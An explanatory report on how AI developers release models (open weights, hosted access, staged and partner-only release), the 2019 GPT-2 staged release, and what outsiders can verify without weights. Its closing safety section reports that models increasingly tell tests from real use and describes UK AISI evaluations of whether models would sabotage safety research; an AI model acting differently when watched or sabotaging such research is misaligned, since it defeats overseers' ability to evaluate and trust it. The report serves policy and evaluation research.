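# Publishing AI Model Weights at Announcement or Staging Access: The Arguments and the Role of Reproducibility

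## What can a developer publish when it announces a model?

When AI developers announce a new model, some publish it for anyone to download, some sell access to it over the internet, and some describe it without giving anyone outside the company access. Solaiman (2023) argues in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that the central tension in the dispute over these choices is that closed releases concentrate power in a few rich organizations, while open ones make harmful uses harder to control.

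The dispute is mostly about weights, the numbers that a training program adjusts until a model performs well. A model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude consists largely of these numbers, often hundreds of billions of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model or fine-tune it, which means altering it by training it further on new examples.

A developer can let people use a model without giving them a copy of its weights. Under hosted access, the developer keeps the weights, and users send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call on another. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, counts Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of the Chinese firm DeepSeek among these, and distinguishes them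 from models such as Claude and GPT, which users can reach only through an API.

A fully open model comes with its training data and training code as well as downloadable weights. Lambert, who helped build OLMo, names it and Pythia, from the research collective EleutherAI, as examples. NVIDIA's Nemotron models fall in between because the company publishes much of their training data but not all of it. With the weights alone, an outsider can run, measure and change a model, but cannot look up what it learned from or train it again from the start. Solaiman writes that training code, settings and a detailed technical paper all help with replication, but nobody can replicate the same model without its original data.

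Most published weights also carry a licence. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, which allows nearly any use. Other licences add conditions. The one for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, requires a security review for businesses above a $10 billion threshold. Lambert notes that courts have not tested many of these terms. A licence gives the developer a legal claim against a user it can identify and sue, but no technical control over that user's copy.

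### Five choices on the day

The most generous choice is to publish the weights on the day of the announcement. Amazon (2026) did this with Ergo, a model for programming and office tasks, on 1 December 2026. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that customers can download the weights, run Ergo on their own hardware and customize it with their own data, or use the copy on Amazon's cloud service Bedrock. Amazon can change or withdraw the Bedrock copy at any time. It can also take down the download page, but it cannot change or withdraw the copies that people have already made.

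A developer can instead publish the weights after a delay. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reports that Zhipu, under its international brand Z.ai, launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and promised to publish the weights two weeks later, after further safety evaluation. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) dates the launch to 14 August and the publication to 28 August. Until the developer publishes the weights, users can access only what it chooses to host, and it can retrain the model, postpone publication or cancel it. After publication, the developer is in the same position as Amazon with Ergo.

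A developer can also keep the weights and offer only hosted access, as Anthropic does by selling general access to Claude Fable 5.1. Users can query the model and build products on it, but they cannot keep a copy or examine its internals. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) notes that the operator of an API can monitor requests, limit their rate and block a user at any time. The developer can also replace the model behind the API without notice, which makes faults easier to fix but makes it harder for a scientist to repeat last year's experiment on the same model.

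Some developers give a model only to chosen partners. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding flaws in software, to a group of organizations for defensive use, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, according to its *Project Glasswing* page. Partners can use such a model on the developer's terms, nobody else can use it, and access can end. According to notices on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, a successor, Mythos 5, became unavailable, and Anthropic later restored it for a set of US organizations after the US government approved. Neither a company nor a government could have switched off copies that people had downloaded.

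Finally, a developer can announce a model without releasing any part of it. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits the solution to an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", which OpenAI already offered to users. Readers received the proof but had no access to the internal model, which was still in training. OpenAI could still decide how to release it, or whether to release it at all.

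In practice developers mix these choices. Ergo is both hosted and downloadable. Whether a model has been released can also depend on the user. In June 2026 Anthropic launched one underlying model under two names: Claude Fable 5 for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. (Safeguards are the measures a developer takes against misuse, such as training a model to refuse, filtering requests, monitoring use and banning accounts.) Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the next version.

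### The gradient of release

Solaiman's 2023 paper sets out six levels to replace the choice between "open" and "closed," and places systems from 2018 to 2022 along them. Solaiman works at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download.

| Level | Example | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | DeepMind's Gopher | At most an announcement and selected samples |
| Gradual or staged | OpenAI's GPT-2 | More of the system at each step |
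| Hosted | The image generator Midjourney | A place to type requests and see results |
| Cloud or API | OpenAI's GPT-3 | Automated queries, and sometimes fine-tuning |
| Downloadable | Meta's OPT-175B | The weights, but not every other component |
| Fully open | BLOOM, from the BigScience research community | Weights, data, code and documentation |

Levels further down the table let outsiders audit and study more but leave the developer with less control. At several levels, the developer must also decide whether to admit everyone or screen applicants. Solaiman thinks screening works better for hosted models, where the developer can revoke an account, than for downloadable ones, where an approved researcher can pass the file to a colleague.

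Solaiman also found that releases over those five years were mostly open until GPT-2 in 2019. After that, language models with fewer than six billion weights still tended to be open, while more powerful ones, especially those from large companies, tended to be closed. The open-weight models of 2026 no longer fit that pattern. Ergo, for example, has 1.1 trillion weights and comes from one of the largest companies in the world.

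Staged release fits the scale badly because it describes a movement from one level to another, while the other five levels describe what access outsiders have at a given moment. Solaiman lists GPT-2 as "staged" because of how OpenAI first released it, but anyone can download it today.

### Who can use what a developer has released

*Beyond Release*, by Solaiman and co-authors, argues that a published file is of little use to someone who cannot run it. The paper separates release, meaning whether a component is available, from access, meaning whether people can use it. It says access depends on resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces, tools and skill) and utility (for instance, whether the model works well in the user's language).

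The hardware cost can be estimated from the memory a model needs, which is roughly its number of weights multiplied by the bytes per weight. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, so it needs 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, or 405 gigabytes if the user rounds the weights to one byte each. An NVIDIA H100, a standard AI chip at the time, has 80 gigabytes of memory and cost about $25,000. Solaiman and colleagues calculate that the smaller version needs at least eight of these chips, or $200,000, and that the larger one needs twelve, or $300,000, to handle texts of the maximum length. These figures exclude servers and electricity.

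Newer models do not need less memory. By the same arithmetic, Ergo would take up about 1,100 gigabytes at one byte per weight. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a report that Amazon optimized the model for its own chips, so it is unclear how easily others can run it at first. Cornelißen puts the minimum for GLM-5.3 at 217 gigabytes and calls the hardware hurdle brutal.

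A user without the chips to run a large model can rent them by the hour, or pay a company that already runs the model. DeepSeek, for example, charged between $0.07 and $1.10 per million tokens (word fragments) for its V3 model in early 2025. Smaller models trained on the outputs of a large one, a technique known as distillation, may run on a personal computer. But a user who pays for someone else's copy has hosted access, and the host can monitor use and refuse requests. An open-weight model may therefore reach fewer people directly than a closed model with a free chat page.

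*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University research report, makes a similar point about poorer countries. Even with an open licence, people cannot use a system if they lack the data, computing power or expertise to operate it.

The expense is probably a poor safety measure, although it can hold back attackers. A bill of $200,000 stops a student or a small university department but would hardly trouble a government or a well-funded criminal group.

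### Two meanings of staged release

The phrase "staged release" has changed meaning since 2019, which causes confusion when one side of an argument uses the old sense and the other uses the new one. In the old sense, a developer publishes smaller, weaker versions of a model first and the full version last, as OpenAI did when it released the weights of GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months.

In the newer sense, everyone gets the same model, but at different times. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports, for example, that Anthropic began with nearly 50 partners and then invited about 150 more organizations. Such a sequence may end in downloadable weights or stop at paying users.

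Publishing a small version of a model first lets anyone test it, including in ways the developer did not foresee, but the larger version may be able to do things that the small one cannot. Giving partners early access lets them test the full model. However, there are only a few partners, and the developer chose them partly because it trusted them, so their behavior is a poor guide to what a malicious user would try.

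### Why the choice is lopsided in time

A developer that withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, but it cannot take them back once it has published them. It can ask Hugging Face and other sites to remove the files, which Solaiman and colleagues think can limit malicious users' access, but existing copies will keep working. The developer also cannot repair those copies. If someone finds a way to strip out the safeguards, the developer can put a fix into the next version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep using it.

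Users often want this permanence. A hospital or laboratory that runs its own copy keeps its data in-house and has a model that does not change from year to year or disappear when a supplier changes its plans.

The imbalance also makes accidents more serious, so staged access depends on how well the developer secures the files. Stability AI, a British company, offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model in 2022 and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

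For a developer that is unsure whether its model is dangerous, all this is a reason to wait. Waiting delays the release of a model that may turn out to be harmless, but it avoids a mistake that the developer could not undo if the model turns out to be dangerous. That argument is sound, but it applies equally on every later day, so it cannot by itself determine when to publish. The delay also causes a permanent loss, since nobody gets back the months in which they could have studied or used the model. To justify a particular wait, a developer needs to say what it expects to learn or fix in the meantime.

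### Checking a result and rebuilding a model

Reproducibility bears on the choice in two largely unrelated ways. One is that outsiders can confirm a claim about a model, or a discovery made with it. OpenAI, for example, published its fluid-flow proof both as a written argument and in a form for Lean, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical proof. Anyone can run that check without the model. It confirms the theorem, but not OpenAI's statement that its agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. Where outsiders need the weights to check a claim, science loses something if the developer withholds them.

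The other sense is rebuilding a model, which means training one of equal ability without the original weights, even if the two differ internally. Amazon had no access to the weights of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but in Amazon's own tests on software engineering tasks, which it kept out of the training data, Ergo solved 65.4% and GPT-5.5 solved 55.3%. Only OpenAI has the weights of GPT-5.5, but anyone with the hardware can now download a model that does better on those tasks. The newer closed models are still ahead for now, with GPT-6 Astra solving 80.8% in the same test. Withholding a model's weights can protect people only until a downloadable model matches its abilities.

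## What did the staged release of GPT-2 show?

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and withheld the full version because it feared misuse. By the time it published that version in November, three other groups had published models of about the same size.

GPT-2 was weak by today's standards, but its text was far more coherent than that of earlier models. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and it could continue a few opening lines for a page or more. A good result usually took several tries. Even on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit, only about half the samples were reasonable, and the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

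### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) described a model with 1.5 billion weights, or parameters. Outsiders could download only a version with 124 million (OpenAI first said 117 million), about 8% of the full size. OpenAI worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or produce spam and abuse in bulk. It acknowledged that some researchers could rebuild the model, but thought that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and leave more time for discussion.

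Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews, and he reports in it that OpenAI staff had other motives too. They wanted to set a precedent before models became more dangerous, and to speak before Google did. In January, Google researchers had listed writing long, realistic articles among the exciting uses of a related system, and OpenAI expected Google to publish its models in the usual way.

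In its February announcement, OpenAI promised only to discuss its release strategy again in six months. It first mentioned "staged release" in May, when it published a version with 355 million weights. It judged this version riskier than the smallest one but much less risky than the full model, and thought many others could already train something similar.

On 20 August OpenAI published a version with 774 million weights, about half the full size. By then it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had published a full-size model. It planned to release the full version within a few months unless misuse of the new version or its partners' research gave it reason not to.

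OpenAI released the full model on 5 November. Its main stated reasons were that readers found the model's text only slightly more believable than the August version's and that there had been no strong evidence of misuse. Larger models from other developers were already available, but OpenAI said it wanted to finish the staged release as a test case. A senior employee admitted to Shevlane that these other models had contributed to the decision to release.

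### What OpenAI and its partners studied

OpenAI gave four outside research groups access to the larger versions of GPT-2. One group, at Cornell University, studied how credible readers found the model's text. *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) reports the results. Brundage worked for OpenAI.

The researchers took a New York Times story about the US seizure of a North Korean cargo ship and used GPT-2 to generate a continuation from the first sentence or two. They recruited about 500 people online for each of the three larger versions. Each participant read one story and rated it on a four-step scale from "very credible" to "not at all credible." In one group, 72% judged GPT-2's text credible, compared with 83% for the real newspaper story. On a ten-point credibility score, the 355-million-parameter version got 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version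 6.72 and the full model 6.91.

These figures are for GPT-2 outputs that people had screened. According to the study's *Appendix* (2020), the researchers discarded the least convincing outputs, looking for bad grammar, factual errors and loss of topic, such as one output that drifted into an Easter recipe. Some mistakes got through, and one story in the survey made a congressman the chairman of a committee that does not exist. The design is reasonable because a propagandist would probably select outputs in the same way, but it provides little evidence about unedited text produced in bulk. Kreps and colleagues also found that reading the stories did little to change people's views on policy.

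In August, OpenAI said the 72% figure from this research made it more cautious about releasing language models. In November, it said the small gain in credibility from the August version to the full one made it more inclined to release. Both inferences are sensible, but the larger gain, from 6.07 to 6.72, came with the version OpenAI had already published in August. By this measure, withholding the full version in November would have achieved little.

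A second partner, a terrorism research center at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, tested misuse by fine-tuning GPT-2 on texts from four ideological positions: white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism. The fine-tuned models could write propaganda for each position. This showed that extremists could adapt the model, but not that any had done so or that the propaganda would persuade anyone. A third partner, the University of Oregon, studied bias, and a fourth, the University of Texas at Austin, studied how well detectors recognized the output of fine-tuned models.

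OpenAI trained an existing language model to distinguish GPT-2's output from ordinary web pages. This detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, a rate OpenAI considered too low for use without human judgment and other clues, such as information about the account posting the text. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

Because most text online comes from people, a detector that is right 95% of the time about both human and machine-written posts can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Suppose a website has 10,000 posts, of which GPT-2 wrote 100. The detector would catch 95 of those but also flag 495 of the 9,900 human posts, so about five out of six flagged posts would be human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag only about ten human posts.

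### OpenGPT-2

On 22 August, two days after OpenAI's third release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published a model with 1.5 billion weights. They were master's students at Brown University with no earlier experience of language modeling. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues estimated that training the model cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google supplied for free.

The students adapted code from Grover, a model that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built to write and detect fake news. Like OpenAI, they collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to. OpenAI had not explained in detail how it cleaned its data, so the students had to decide how to clean theirs. Their model's scores were similar to GPT-2's on most tests. Shevlane places it slightly below the full GPT-2 and above the 774-million-parameter version.

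The $50,000 covers one training run. Gokaslan told Shevlane that the whole project used about $500,000 of free computing over ten runs, most of it wasted because the first run was the best. He thought someone willing to wait more than a month could train such a model for under $10,000. So the cost would have deterred a casual prankster but not a government.

Gokaslan and Cohen argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to rebuild, which it was not. They also thought large language models were the best tools for detecting text written by such models. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Cohen argued that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

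OpenAI's results give this argument some support, since its detector became more reliable when it trained on the output of larger models. But researchers did not need the weights for that, because OpenAI had published about 250,000 samples from each version of GPT-2, including the full one, in May. The samples were less useful for studying an attacker who changes how the model picks its words, which can make the text harder to detect. Grover's developers wanted to study this kind of attack. According to their lead author, Rowan Zellers, OpenAI offered them only a restricted demonstration that did not allow it, so they built their own model.

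Shevlane doubts that even a good detector would have been enough, because websites would have to pay to run it and users would have to accept it.

 

Restricting access to GPT-2 also weakened the staged release. Gokaslan and Cohen, two Brown students, had first wanted to study GPT-2 and, like Zellers, built a substitute when they could not get it. They based their model on the training code that Grover's developers had published in May.

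### Leahy's decision

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced a rebuild of GPT-2 in June. He had spent about 200 hours on it and used roughly $43,000 worth of free computing from Google. He believed OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed, and said he would publish the weights on 1 July unless someone changed his mind.

OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, and two of GPT-2's developers talked to Leahy for about an hour. Clark described possible misuse in more detail than OpenAI had in public, including Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy took the danger more seriously afterward but still leaned toward publishing.

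Buck Shlegeris, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, then made a different argument to Leahy. He said that releasing this particular model would probably do little direct harm, but that it mattered whether AI researchers got used to waiting when a colleague had safety concerns, because later models might be truly dangerous. Leahy agreed at once and kept the weights private. He did not want to become famous as the first person to break the norm.

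His model turned out to be poor. The table gives its perplexity, which measures a model's uncertainty about the next word. A perplexity of 20 is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely words, so lower is better.

| Test | Full GPT-2 | Leahy's model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles) | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA (last words of passages from novels) | 8.63 | 109.47 |
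| Penn Treebank (newspaper text) | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy thought his model wrote no better than the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, but his training settings differed, and Zellers thought he had used too little data. Leahy called his decision to withhold the weights mostly symbolic, though he thought someone might have used them as a shortcut to a better model.

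He learned how weak the model was only after OpenAI helped him measure it. His case is a reason to be careful with OpenAI's count of more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, because OpenAI did not say how well their models performed.

### The debate over publication norms

Many researchers objected to OpenAI's decision from the start. Some called it a publicity stunt, and others complained that journalists had tried the model before scientists could. One joked on Twitter that GPT-2 was apparently dangerous because it had improved the record on a Wikipedia test by 0.8 points of perplexity. AI usually advances in small steps, so it is hard to say which step makes a model too risky to publish, and a developer that says its own model is too risky also appears to be boasting.

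*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), which fast.ai published the day after the announcement, argued for release but did not claim to settle the question. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* took the other side, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that researchers had to consider how people would misuse what they released.

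Several companies followed OpenAI's lead. Hugging Face said it would not release a larger model until OpenAI did. AI21 Labs also held back, although it thought OpenAI overestimated the danger of fake news. NVIDIA trained a model with 8.3 billion weights and published the code but not the weights. An OpenAI employee attributed this decision to fear of bad publicity. In early 2020 Microsoft withheld the weights of a 17-billion-weight model.

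Other developers did not wait to release their models. In September 2019 Salesforce published CTRL, a model with 1.6 billion weights that was easier to steer than GPT-2. The company cited scientific reproducibility and the needs of researchers working on defenses. Grover's developers released their largest model the same month, saying that similar models were already public.

Shevlane thinks companies found it easier to hold back because managers can block a publication, while universities have little power over what their researchers publish. But decisions within a company can also conflict. Google's cloud division gave Leahy and the Brown students free computing, apparently to advertise its chips, and asked the students to publish quietly. A few months later, Google withheld the weights of its own chatbot, partly over safety.

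### Time for study, or a model too weak to matter?

Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success and estimates that it delayed malicious users by four to seven months. Kreps and McCain say in *Taking GPT-2 head to head with the New York Times* that the purpose of the delay was to monitor how people used the model and put safeguards in place.

OpenAI used the delay for research, but most of that work did not depend on withholding the model from the public. If OpenAI had published the full version in February, the Cornell and Middlebury teams could have run the same tests, and so could anyone else. Withholding a model helps if defenders finish something useful before attackers start. In November, the main technical defense was a detector that OpenAI considered too inaccurate to use alone. None of the findings led OpenAI to cancel a planned release.

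The other explanation for the lack of visible harm is that GPT-2 was not much use to attackers. OpenAI saw people discuss using it for spam and phishing but found no sign that they had written code or instructions for doing so. OpenGPT-2 was available for 75 days before the full GPT-2, and at the end of that period OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. This suggests that withholding the weights was not what prevented harm. The evidence is weak, though, because 75 days is short, few attackers may have known of OpenGPT-2, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not see every threat.

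Clark later concluded that a forecast can be right about a change but wrong about its timing. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) quotes Clark's comparison with financial traders, who may foresee a change but rarely know when it will come. Willison notes that by 2024, training a model of GPT-2's class cost about $20.

Records from social media and email companies could help decide between the two explanations. If staging held back misuse, machine-written spam and propaganda should have increased once full-size models became available in August and November 2019. If the models were too weak, there should have been little change. CTRL is another useful comparison because Salesforce published it at full size without releasing smaller versions first. If nobody misused CTRL either, GPT-2's stages probably made little difference.

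Even a rise in misuse would show only that the delay had postponed harm. Showing that the study time itself had value would require an example of a defense that researchers completed during the delay and that later stopped attacks. The GPT-2 record contains no such example, so the model's weakness better explains how little went wrong.

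## What can outsiders check about a model without its weights?

Developers usually announce a model with claims about its test scores, safety and training. The scientific case for releasing the weights the same day is that other researchers should be able to test those claims as soon as people start relying on them. Researchers can check many test scores through hosted access, without the weights, but checking claims about training usually requires the data and code as well as the weights.

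### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. To check a published score, a researcher gives the model the same tasks and grades the results. The researcher needs an account and some money, but not the weights. They also need the developer's settings, such as the exact instructions, the tools the model could use and the number of attempts it had. If the developer keeps these private, a lower score may reflect different settings rather than an exaggerated claim.

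An accurate score can also be misleading if the training data contained the test questions, because the model may have memorized the answers. Researchers can write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score drops, but only a search of the training data can show directly whether it contained the test questions.

Evaluators prefer to keep their questions secret for this reason, which is hard with a hosted model because every question passes through the developer's computers. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini on prompts that Google could not see. Google could hide approved parts of its code, and the hardware supplied evidence of which software it was running. Andrew Trask of OpenMined and 29 co-authors published the method in August 2026. They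 knew of no case in which a developer had given an outside evaluator readable weights of a frontier model for such a test. The pilot suggests that the weights and the questions can both stay secret, although the evaluators still had to trust Google at some steps.

### AlphaFold 3

Outsiders can check a claim through hosted access only if they can submit the cases it covers. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of proteins together with the molecules that attach to them, such as DNA and possible drugs. Nature published the paper in May 2024 without the code or weights. Researchers could use the model only through a website, which limited each user to ten predictions a day, according to the GGR Newsletter. At that rate, one user would need 100 days to test 1,000 structures.

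The website also accepted only a short list of small molecules, so outsiders could not use new drug candidates to test one of the paper's main claims, that AlphaFold 3 predicted how drug-like molecules attach to proteins better than existing software. They also could not retrain the model or change its parts to see which ones mattered.

Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center in Philadelphia, a peer reviewer of the AlphaFold 3 paper, repeatedly asked for the code during the review but didn't receive it, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). Dunbrack and other scientists sent Nature a letter of protest on 14 May, and more than 1,000 scientists eventually signed it. GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers* quotes the computational biologist Stephanie Wankowicz on the paper's claims: "We can't test them.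 We can't reproduce them."

DeepMind's stated reason was commercial. Its sister company Isomorphic Labs was using AlphaFold 3 to look for drugs, and DeepMind said the website balanced research access against business interests, according to a Nature news story reprinted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. Nature's editor-in-chief appeared to suggest that biosecurity was also a reason, but ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* points out that DeepMind had never explicitly said so.

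DeepMind soon changed course and promised to release the code within six months. It released the code on 11 November 2024 for non-commercial use. Goddard (2024) noted in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* that academics could apply for the weights by filling in a form, and that approval took two or three days.

By then, Baidu, ByteDance and the American start-up Chai Discovery had built similar models from the published description. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released another, Boltz-1, later that month. These models showed that others could make the method work, but not whether AlphaFold 3 itself performed as DeepMind had reported, because a rebuilt model may do better or worse for reasons unrelated to the original. The restriction kept researchers from testing AlphaFold 3 directly for six months, and DeepMind never claimed a safety benefit that might have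 justified it.

### Hosted models that change or disappear

A researcher who tests a hosted model in March may get different results in June. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy on the same questions about whether numbers were prime fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Much of the second drop came from formatting marks that the June version put around its code, so GPT-4 had not necessarily become worse at programming. But an experiment built on the March version would still have stopped working.

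Developers also retire models. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, a programming model that about 100 research papers had used. After protests, it let researchers apply for continued access, but that access later ended. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, could not repeat most of one study because the study had used a Codex model that was no longer available.

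That study was one of 85 that Angermeir and colleagues examined, all of which described experiments with language models and came from two leading software engineering conferences in 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models. Only 18 of the 69 came with code and data that looked complete, and only five of those would run. Angermeir and colleagues partly reproduced two of the five but could not fully reproduce any. In one of the failures, the original researchers reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of a set of Python programs into other languages, but the rate never rose above 56% in 15 new runs. The original paper did not specify which version of GPT-4 it used, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose one.

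Published weights would have helped only a minority of these studies. Fifty of the 85 papers had missing or severely incomplete code or data, while retired models affected only five of the 18 that looked complete. Researchers who use language models also seem to share their materials less often than their colleagues do. *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* (2025) reports that 18.6% of papers that used language models at one of these conferences over three years earned a badge for making their materials available, compared with 41.4% of the other papers. But researchers need the developer to restore a retired model, while they can still publish code they forgot to share.

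In medicine, the problem affects thousands of papers. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) found 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of 5,242 papers published since 2022. Nearly 78% of the mentions referred to commercial models with closed weights. In 42% of all mentions, the developer had retired the model by the time the paper came out or planned to do so within two years. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.5 in June 2024 and retired it in October 2025, and 57 of the 172 papers that used it came out after its retirement. The study looked at retirement dates rather than failed attempts to repeat the research, and newer models may well confirm many of the findings.

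Hosted models can be retired even faster. The experiments for *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) ended on 11 June 2026, and ten of the 15 hosted models the study named had been retired by 15 July.

Developers offer dated versions as a partial remedy, so a researcher can request "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" instead of whichever GPT-4o is current. OpenAI promises not to make changes that affect the output of these versions, but Angermeir and colleagues note that nobody has shown how well this promise holds. The developer can also retire a dated version. Researchers can save every raw answer, as *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* recommends, so that others can check the scoring and analysis, but saved answers don't show how the model would have answered a different question.

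Published weights solve this problem if someone keeps a copy, and Wolfrath and colleagues want journals to archive them alongside papers that need to remain repeatable for years. This is a good argument for publishing weights eventually but a weak one for publishing them on the first day, because a developer could keep the weights private while selling the model and publish them when it retires the model, and researchers could still repeat the earlier experiments.

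### Why identical weights can give different answers

A researcher may get different answers even with the same weights. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software running it usually picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, which should make the output repeatable.

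In practice it often does not, because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Imagine a computer that keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 and adds one 4, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

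AI chips round numbers only slightly, but they add up so many that the order of addition can affect the result. That order can depend on the type of chip and on how many other users' requests it is handling. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines gave an open-weight Qwen model the same prompt 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). They then rewrote the software so that other requests no longer affected the order in which the model's numbers were added, and all 1,000 answers were identical. A user of a hosted model cannot make that change, because the developer controls the software.

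A scientific finding should hold across many runs, so exact repetition of one run rarely matters. A single run can also mislead. When Angermeir and colleagues repeated a study of how well GPT-3.5 finds security flaws in programs, they ran it 30 times. In one set-up, the share of the model's warnings that were correct ranged from 50% to 82%. A researcher who ran the test once could have reported either figure in good faith. Reporting the range over many runs would fix this, and researchers need only hosted access to do it.

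### How the developer trained the model

James Landay, a director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, argues that publishing weights does too little for science. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), Landay calls such a release "open distribution" rather than an open model. Landay wants developers to also release the training code and tools, and either the data or a thorough account of it that outsiders can audit. Without these, researchers cannot study, for example, how training data shapes a model's cultural assumptions, and can only observe the finished model and guess.

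Outsiders can check more when a model is fully open, as Olmo is. The Allen Institute for AI publishes Olmo's training text and code, along with copies of the model saved at different points during training. A researcher who suspects that Olmo has memorized a test can search the training text for the questions. Someone who wants to know when the model learned to do arithmetic can test the saved copies in order.

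Few outsiders can afford to repeat the full training of a large model, even a fully open one, and those who did would probably get a similar model rather than an identical one because of rounding differences. More often, outsiders train a small model on part of the data, change one thing and compare the results. The strongest models are not fully open, so a finding about a fully open model such as Olmo may not apply to them.

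Landay's objection shows that publishing weights does not make a model reproducible, though researchers can still use the weights to repeat experiments on the finished model and study its internals. But a developer that cites scientific openness as its reason for releasing weights on day one should explain why it is keeping the data and code private.

### Whether the model is safe

Anyone with hosted access can test whether a model refuses to help with a dangerous request. The test covers the whole service, including any filters, which is what matters for ordinary users. It may not reveal whether the model itself refused or a filter blocked the request. That difference is important if the developer later publishes the weights, because the filters will not come with them.

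Good behavior in a test is also weaker evidence than it used to be. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous abilities before release. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*, a list of the safety organization's policy work, includes an argument that outside evaluators therefore need deeper access. With the weights, a researcher can look for internal signs that a model has recognized a test, suppress them and see whether its behavior changes. The developer could let selected researchers run these experiments on its own computers without publishing the weights.

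Governments already test some closed models. The UK AI Security Institute set up simulated tasks in which a model works as a research assistant at an AI company, to check whether it would sabotage safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe the method, which they applied to four models, including Claude Opus 4.1. They also tested whether the models could tell the simulations from real use. Because the institute published its method, other researchers can criticize it or try it on open-weight models.

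The United States has been less open about its process. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that in September 2026 more than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. They wrote in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that the framework "must be public." A confidential review might still stop a dangerous release, but other scientists would have nothing to check.

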